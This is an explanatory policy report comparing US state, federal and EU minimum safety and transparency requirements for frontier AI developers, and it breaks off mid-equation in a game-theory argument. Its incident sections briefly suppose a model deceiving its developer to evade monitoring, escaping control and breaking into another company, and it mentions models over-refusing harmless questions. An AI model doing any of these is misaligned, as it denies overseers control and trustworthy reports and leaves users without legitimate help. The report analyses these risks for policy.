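# Minimum safety and transparency requirements for powerful AI systems, and the case for regulatory caution

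## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Minimum safety and transparency requirements for AI are legal duties that every developer of the most powerful AI models must meet, such as publishing its plan for handling severe risks or reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union, California and New York have enacted some since 2024. The dispute over whether governments should expand, keep or repeal these requirements is about which error is worse: letting companies release a dangerous system unchecked, or blocking or delaying a useful one with rules that are premature, too burdensome or badly written.

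Any policy will sometimes allow a dangerous AI system or delay a harmless one. A stricter check catches more dangerous systems but delays more harmless ones, and a looser check does the reverse. Drug regulators have faced the same tradeoff for decades. Investigators can usually identify patients injured by a bad drug, but nobody can identify those who died because a good drug arrived two years late. With AI, the first error is also hard to see, because the mass-casualty events that legislators write into their definitions are still forecasts.

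People who fear the second error more tend towards regulatory caution. This is the view that new AI-specific rules should wait for demonstrated harm, stay narrow, or give way to existing law, because bad rules are costly and hard to undo. Someone can hold this view and still want courts to apply the ordinary law of fraud, negligence and product liability to AI companies.

### Whom the laws cover, and for what

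The disputed laws target frontier developers, the few companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general AI models. Legislators mostly identify these developers with a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. Some add a revenue test, which exempts small firms. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, and its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before anyone tests the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, notes that the EU sets a lower threshold than US bills do and also lets regulators designate smaller models.

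A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A model card accompanies a particular model and reports its capabilities, limits and safety test results. Both traditionally cover models that the public can use, which leaves a gap around internal use, when a developer runs a model for its own training, testing and research, before release or without releasing it at all.

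In US state laws, "catastrophic risk" means the risk of mass casualties, commonly more than 50 deaths, or of more than $1 billion in damage, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. A "critical safety incident" is an event that a law requires a developer to report, and each law defines it differently.

### Six kinds of duty, from light to heavy

"Regulating AI" can mean anything from a web page to a prohibition. The possible duties run roughly as follows.

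1. Disclosure. The developer decides how to test and when to release, and must publish what it does.
2. Incident reporting. The developer must tell the authorities about critical safety incidents by a deadline, which is 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.
3. Third-party audit. An outside body checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether its safeguards are adequate.
4. Duty of care. The law sets a standard of conduct, usually "reasonable care" against some named harm, and a court decides afterwards whether the developer met it.
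5. Pre-deployment approval, also called licensing. The developer may not release a model until a government body permits it. OpenAI openly advocated this in 2023.
6. Ban. Nobody may build or release a certain kind of system, at least for a time.

The steps are ordered by how much of the decision the law takes away from the developer. Cost follows this order only loosely, because an audit against a vague standard could easily cost more than a modest duty of care. Some proposals fall between two steps. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would let developers release models without approval by default but, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative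 Greg Casar is at the far end of the order, because it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) offers another way to sort the same duties, by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Approval requirements and bans apply before harm occurs, while incident reporting applies afterwards. A duty of care also appears to apply afterwards, though the prospect of a lawsuit is meant to change behaviour beforehand. This distinction will matter a great deal to someone who thinks the worst harms allow no recovery.

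### When a rule is worth having

A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreements. A rule is worth having when

p × q × L > C

p is the probability of grave harm in a given year, L is the size of the loss if it happens, and q is the share of the harm that the rule prevents beyond what developers would prevent anyway. C is the rule's full yearly cost, including compliance staff and the value lost when useful products are delayed or never released. The expected yearly loss is p × L without the rule and p × (1 − q) × L with it, so the rule reduces the expected yearly loss by p × q × L.

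As a hypothetical example, if L is $1 trillion and q is 10%, then q × L is $100 billion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year then pays for itself if p is above 1%, while one that costs $50 billion a year does so only if p is above 50%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the danger and still disagree about the law, because one has a cheap rule in mind and the other an expensive one.

The value of q matters as much. If the rule prevents only 1% of the harm, the cheap version needs p above 10%. The expensive version cannot be worth its cost whatever the value of p, because q × L is only $10 billion and p cannot exceed one. A law that makes developers publish what they already publish has both q and C near zero, and its value depends on whether they would otherwise have stopped publishing. A rule could even have a negative q if it increased the risk by moving safety staff from testing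 to paperwork, or by moving development to less careful companies.

State laws usually set the floor for a catastrophe at $1 billion in harm. With L at that floor and q still at 10%, the rule would save $100 million a year even if such an event were certain every year. That is a tenth of what the cheap rule costs. So the case for any expensive rule has to rest on harms far above the legal floor, or on many smaller ones.

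Most disagreements about AI law are about one of these variables. Whether companies keep their safety promises without a law and whether audits find anything are both questions about q. Capability tests and incidents provide evidence about p and L. Competition with China can count as a cost, if the worry is lost business, or as a smaller q, if the worry is that a less careful rival will take the lead.

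Nobody has measured p. The inequality also treats a trillion-dollar loss as one the world can recover from, whereas some of the feared harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. It ignores how small yearly probabilities add up, too. A 1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade. But rules can also be hard to reverse, because the agencies, compliance departments and precedents that a law creates tend to outlast the reasons for them.

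The inequality also doesn't account for who bears the costs and losses. The developer and its customers bear most of C, while L falls largely on people who never bought the product. Almost no company could fully compensate them for a loss of $1 trillion. A rule that passes the test can therefore still treat someone unfairly, and some rules that fail it would protect people who never agreed to the risk.

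A rule can also lead to deaths. Suppose it delayed by one year a medicine that would have saved 5,000 people. At a hypothetical $10 million per life, that loss is $50 billion, which would make the cheap rule in the example the expensive one even if companies spent nothing on compliance. Smaller losses are easy to overlook too, because no company would list them in its compliance budget. For example, Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability or heavy content restrictions could make language models refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics, and so become worse teachers and research assistants.

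### How the dispute reached its present state

American policy began with promises, turned against regulation, and has partly turned back.

- July 2023: seven companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, give the White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill with much heavier duties than any US frontier law since.
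- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter successor built on published safety frameworks.
- December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies against state AI laws.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House begins to consider government review before release.
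- June 2026: the resulting order makes that review voluntary, in the same month that an export-control directive cuts off non-US citizens from Mythos and its sister model Claude Fable 5.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

CSIS notes that the most demanding of these state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. This is evidence of what legislatures will pass, but it leaves open whether the lighter laws prevent much harm.

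The moratorium and the executive order both concern preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt by statute, and the 2025 moratorium would have done so without replacing state safety rules with federal ones. After the Senate removed it, the administration tried other means. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a litigation team solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withholds part of a federal broadband fund from any state whose AI rules count as "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws already conflict with federal ones. None of these actions is a statute, and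 Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. No court had ruled on the question by the end of November.

The midterms changed that argument. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is now reworking the bill around floor preemption, under which a federal minimum replaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. Any bill still needs the signature of a president who has opposed state AI rules for most of his term.

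### What the public and experts say

Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). About six in ten adults and 56% of the experts chose "not far enough". Another 16% of adults and 21% of experts were unsure (McClain and colleagues, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025), so at most about a quarter of either group worried more about government going too far. Most Democrats (64%) and most Republicans (55%) chose "not far enough".

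The experts' answer is more interesting because they were far more hopeful about the technology. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This suggests that people can worry about lax rules and still be optimistic about AI. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and the results represent only those who replied. Their knowledge of how to build a model also doesn't necessarily help them predict what a law will do. Both surveys date from 2024, before the change of administration.

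More recent polls of the public found similar results. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adults thought government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in October 66% wanted more regulation, up six points in ten months, while 12% wanted less.

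The same public doubts that government can regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over that period, distrust rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, so the answers probably reflect feelings about whoever is in office. The overall figure for companies was 59%. In terms of the inequality, many people want a rule but suspect that its q is low.

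Few of these questions include a tradeoff. When pollsters do ask about competing goals, the second error reappears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans want AI development to slow down, though very few want it to stop, and that most think the country must develop AI faster than China does. It is hard to see how a law could deliver all of that. In an October poll reported in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten called it highly important for government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

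The exit polls of November 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that they were a major factor for over half. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found AI at the bottom of his list of what drove votes, at 1%. The most likely explanation is the form of the question, since a voter can call many things a major factor and still name the cost of living when asked what decided their vote.

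Local votes on data centers are also a weak guide to what voters think about AI safety law. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Cato favours light regulation, and it is right to draw these distinctions. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also the ones who oppose a data center nearby, so the two attitudes are connected. But a person can vote against a data center over its electricity bill and have no opinion on whether its owner should publish a safety framework.

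## What existing and proposed minimum requirements demand

Three US states have enacted frontier safety laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). These laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost unchanged. The EU AI Act regulates the same companies in a different way. None of the four laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

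### Which developers the laws cover

Each state law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, a computer does about two operations per parameter to process it (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which gives the factor of six. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the state threshold. With half as many tokens, it would take 6 × 10^25, which is below the state threshold but well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

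The threshold is a total of 10^26 operations. Some summaries, including CSIS's otherwise careful comparison, mistakenly describe it as operations per second, but a threshold of 10^26 operations per second would cover nobody. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would perform 10^20 operations per second and reach the actual threshold after about 12 days at full speed.

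Developers must count the operations they spend on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those of the original run, so a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. It could also miss dangerous models if better methods let developers train them with less computing power. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

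Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

### What they must publish

The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with a copy and enough hardware run the model).

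The company decides what to put under each heading. It could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it. SB 53 adds legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. The developer can still weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The more specific a framework is, the more ways a company has to violate it, so its lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. New York's wording leaves a little less room for vagueness, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.

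Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can provide all this in a model card. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

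New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first version before it took effect, substituted a text close to California's and added a registration requirement. A large developer must file a statement that names its main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the law gives the regulator no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

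New York's regulator is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write further rules, including extra reporting duties, so the requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature. An agency can respond to a new danger faster than a legislature can, but it can also add paperwork that the legislature would not have approved.

Illinois has a similar registration rule, with yearly renewal. The engrossed text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

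### Internal use and whistleblowers

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, so a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own research doesn't have to publish one. But each large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

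None of these requirements directly restricts internal use. A developer that concludes its unreleased model could cause a catastrophe has to summarise that conclusion for a state office and do whatever its own framework prescribes.

Employees may be the only people who can tell the authorities that something is wrong. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In California, if an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

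The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no such section. The final version dropped it along with third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

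### What counts as an incident, and how fast developers must report it

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

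Because of the injury conditions, a foreign intelligence service's theft of a model's weights is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states if nobody is hurt. If a model escapes its developer's control and then breaks into another company, that is probably not a critical safety incident either, as long as nobody is injured, the damage is modest and the model did not deceive its developer.

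The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the requirements further. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, but all the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, a model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A thousand small frauds that add up to $1 billion would not count. Regulators will therefore hear little about near misses, which would be some of the best evidence about p, the yearly probability of grave harm.

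California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are confidential, but the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

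### How the EU's duties differ

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties by other means.

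The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from the state laws. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company proceeds with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria, so this is far from government approval, but the state laws have no comparable condition. The EU also covers harms that US legislators left out. CSIS lists large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks, and infrastructure disruption and environmental damage among the harms.

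Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of weights in the earlier example would count as a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
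|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission; no revenue test |
| Publication | Safety framework; transparency report for each release | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus audit report | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
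| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same | Duty to assess risks from development as well as use |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | None in the act | Protection for safety staff | EU whistleblower rules; Code bars retaliation |
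| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcement so far | No public action known | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | No public fine known |

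Secondary summaries often get the dates wrong. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* dates the RAISE Act's start to 1 July 2027, but the official code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* dates Illinois's transparency reporting to 2028, but the engrossed bill applies that date to the framework and the audit, not to the report that accompanies each release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also reports that the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027 and that only some obligations wait another year.

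Among US requirements, only SB 53 has been in force for any length of time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, and California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under it since. This could mean that companies comply, that the state has not looked hard for violations, or that the law forbids little that companies were doing. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the incident reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

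### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose company A trains the 1.2 × 10^26 model from the earlier example and has $20 billion in yearly revenue. Every duty in the table applies to it. If it ignored its own safety framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. The state penalties can hardly deter A by themselves, so their effect depends on how much A fears the publicity or a court finding that it misled the public.

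Company B trains an identical model but has $300 million in revenue. In California it must publish a transparency report with basic product information, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow the whistleblower rules. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments or send the state anything about internal use. In all three states, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. So if B failed to report an incident, the attorney general could not fine it under that clause, although a California employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

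B's model is just as dangerous as A's. The revenue test keeps compliance costs off small firms, but it also counts a laboratory as small if it has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing on sale yet. In the EU, B would owe the same systemic-risk duties as A.

Company C downloads a model of this size and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, a tiny fraction of the threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used, so C has no duties under either frontier law. Illinois's definition omits this condition, which leaves slightly more room to argue that C is covered, but C is probably outside it as well. European Commission guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if it uses more than about a third of the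 original computing power, and C uses far less. These limits spare thousands of small businesses, but they also mean that none of these frontier duties would apply to C even if it removed the model's safeguards during fine-tuning.

### The heavier law that California rejected

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large fine-tuning modification would also have had duties. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says none of the newer state bills include it.

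In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

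Newsom then convened a working group whose report shaped SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Yet SB 53 does little to answer Newsom's objections, because it kept the 10^26 threshold and doesn't take into account how anyone uses the model. Instead, it made the duties lighter. This may still be a reasonable answer, because a crude test of danger does less damage when failing it means having to publish a document than when it means a ban on release.

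### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal in Congress. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would set up a national, risk-based framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees.

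The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the state laws in many ways but differs in whom it covers. It counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the law to developers that spend less.

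The incident definition is also much wider. It drops the injury conditions, so developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control within 72 hours. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might not know whether a coding agent that deleted the wrong files would count. Penalties reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues and apply to every frontier developer, including small ones.

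The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which has no equivalent in the state laws. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and using it would take several steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
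2. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
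5. The developer may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the maximum penalty for disobeying an order at $10 million per violation per day and lists wilful violations as criminal. It also describes this procedure as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which gives developers some protection against improvised restrictions.

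The order would also cover versions made by altering the model's weights, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An independent company would therefore probably be free to keep using a copy it had already downloaded, which seriously limits the power to recall an open model.

Someone worried about government abuse could object to two features of this power. First, courts generally cannot review a provisional order before a final one exists, so one political appointee could make a model unavailable for up to 45 days. The appointee must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Second, the bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material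 risk, a literal reader could conclude that the harm need not be imminent.

The sponsors did include some restraints. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days and cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity without materially different facts. It is also hard to design an emergency power that requires a judge's approval first and is fast enough to matter. But a tighter definition of "imminent" would do little harm in a real emergency.

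### What would happen to state law

The federal proposals treat state law differently. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The draft also contained federal duties, including a transparency and incident-reporting section that the Institute for Law & AI compares to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would therefore have put federal duties in place of the state rules, unlike the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's preemption could have reached all three state frontier laws.

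The FRONTIER Act has no time limit but covers fewer subjects. Trahan's office summarises section 9 as barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy. The summary cites SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of statute it means, but all three are already law, so they don't clearly fit the word "new". Whistleblower protection isn't among the displaced subjects, so California's rules against retaliation would arguably survive.

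The timing of preemption could matter as much as its scope. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal safety framework. If preemption began at once, the United States could go a year with no law requiring a safety framework. Floor preemption would remove that risk, because state laws at least as strict as the federal minimum would stay in force.

State legislators prepared for federal action. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and New York and Illinois have similar provisions. At least for incident reports, this gives developers most of the convenience of a single national standard without displacing state law. California also bars local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and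 Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill based on a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account drawn mainly from unnamed Senate aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

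The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who runs the tests may determine how useful the duty is, because a government that relies on a developer's own tests would usually learn of a danger only after the developer had found it.

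## The case for requiring minimum safety and transparency first

Supporters of minimum requirements argue that even a careful AI company, under ordinary commercial pressure, will take more risk than the public would accept. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this argument. The group of 24 behind the paper included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they concluded that "self-regulation is unlikely to provide sufficient protection". The case for minimum requirements combines several claims, some of them much stronger than others.

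### Most of the loss falls on outsiders

Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. A lawsuit can make the developer pay for some of that loss, but a court cannot collect more than the developer has.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is considering a safety test that costs $2 billion and would remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The test would save the public $10 billion in expected losses, five times its cost. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so removing the 1% chance is worth only $500 million to its owners, who do better by skipping the test.

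The gap is smaller for bigger companies. This test would make financial sense for any developer worth more than $200 billion, and several of the largest are. But that calculation assumes that courts and claimants survive the disaster, and that a court would attribute the whole loss to the developer, which would be difficult if a terrorist had used the model as one tool among many.

### Developers know more than anyone who could check them

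A developer can study a model for months before release, while outsiders see mostly what the company chooses to show them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Governor Newsom's working group, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It also describes how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, though it says it isn't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. Its principle is "trust but verify", meaning that governments should use the companies' expertise and have someone else check their claims.

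Developers also don't fully know how their own models behave. Anderljung and colleagues describe how users discovered after release that language models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, another user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. A law that only makes companies publish what they know would miss dangers nobody has looked for, which is one reason some supporters also want compulsory testing.

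The advantage is probably greatest for models that a company uses only internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes this point about AI systems that do AI research. Its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says that companies hold the evidence on whether such automation dramatically speeds up progress and have reasons to keep it private.

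### Competition punishes the firm that tests longest

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or skip the tests and release it sooner. The table gives their profits, with A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whether or not B tests, and the same is true of B. So both skip and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested.

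A law that makes both firms test gives each a payoff of 6. A penalty can enforce it if its expected value exceeds 2, the amount a firm gains by skipping tests whether or not the other firm tests. If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 8. A law that covers only A leaves A with 2 and B with 8, so A is worse off than with no law. This is why supporters insist on a common minimum.

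The game also explains how a company can sincerely ask for a law but decline to be the only one following its terms. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

Competition and externalities are different problems, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models them separately. If both firms earned 7 by skipping, both would skip, and only outsiders would lose. A firm with no rivals would face no competitive pressure, but it would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders.

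Real firms also meet more than once. Suppose each firm tests as long as the other does, and skips forever after the other has skipped once. A firm that cheats gets 8 now and 4 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, cheating doesn't pay when

6 / (1 − d) ≥ 8 + 4d / (1 − d)

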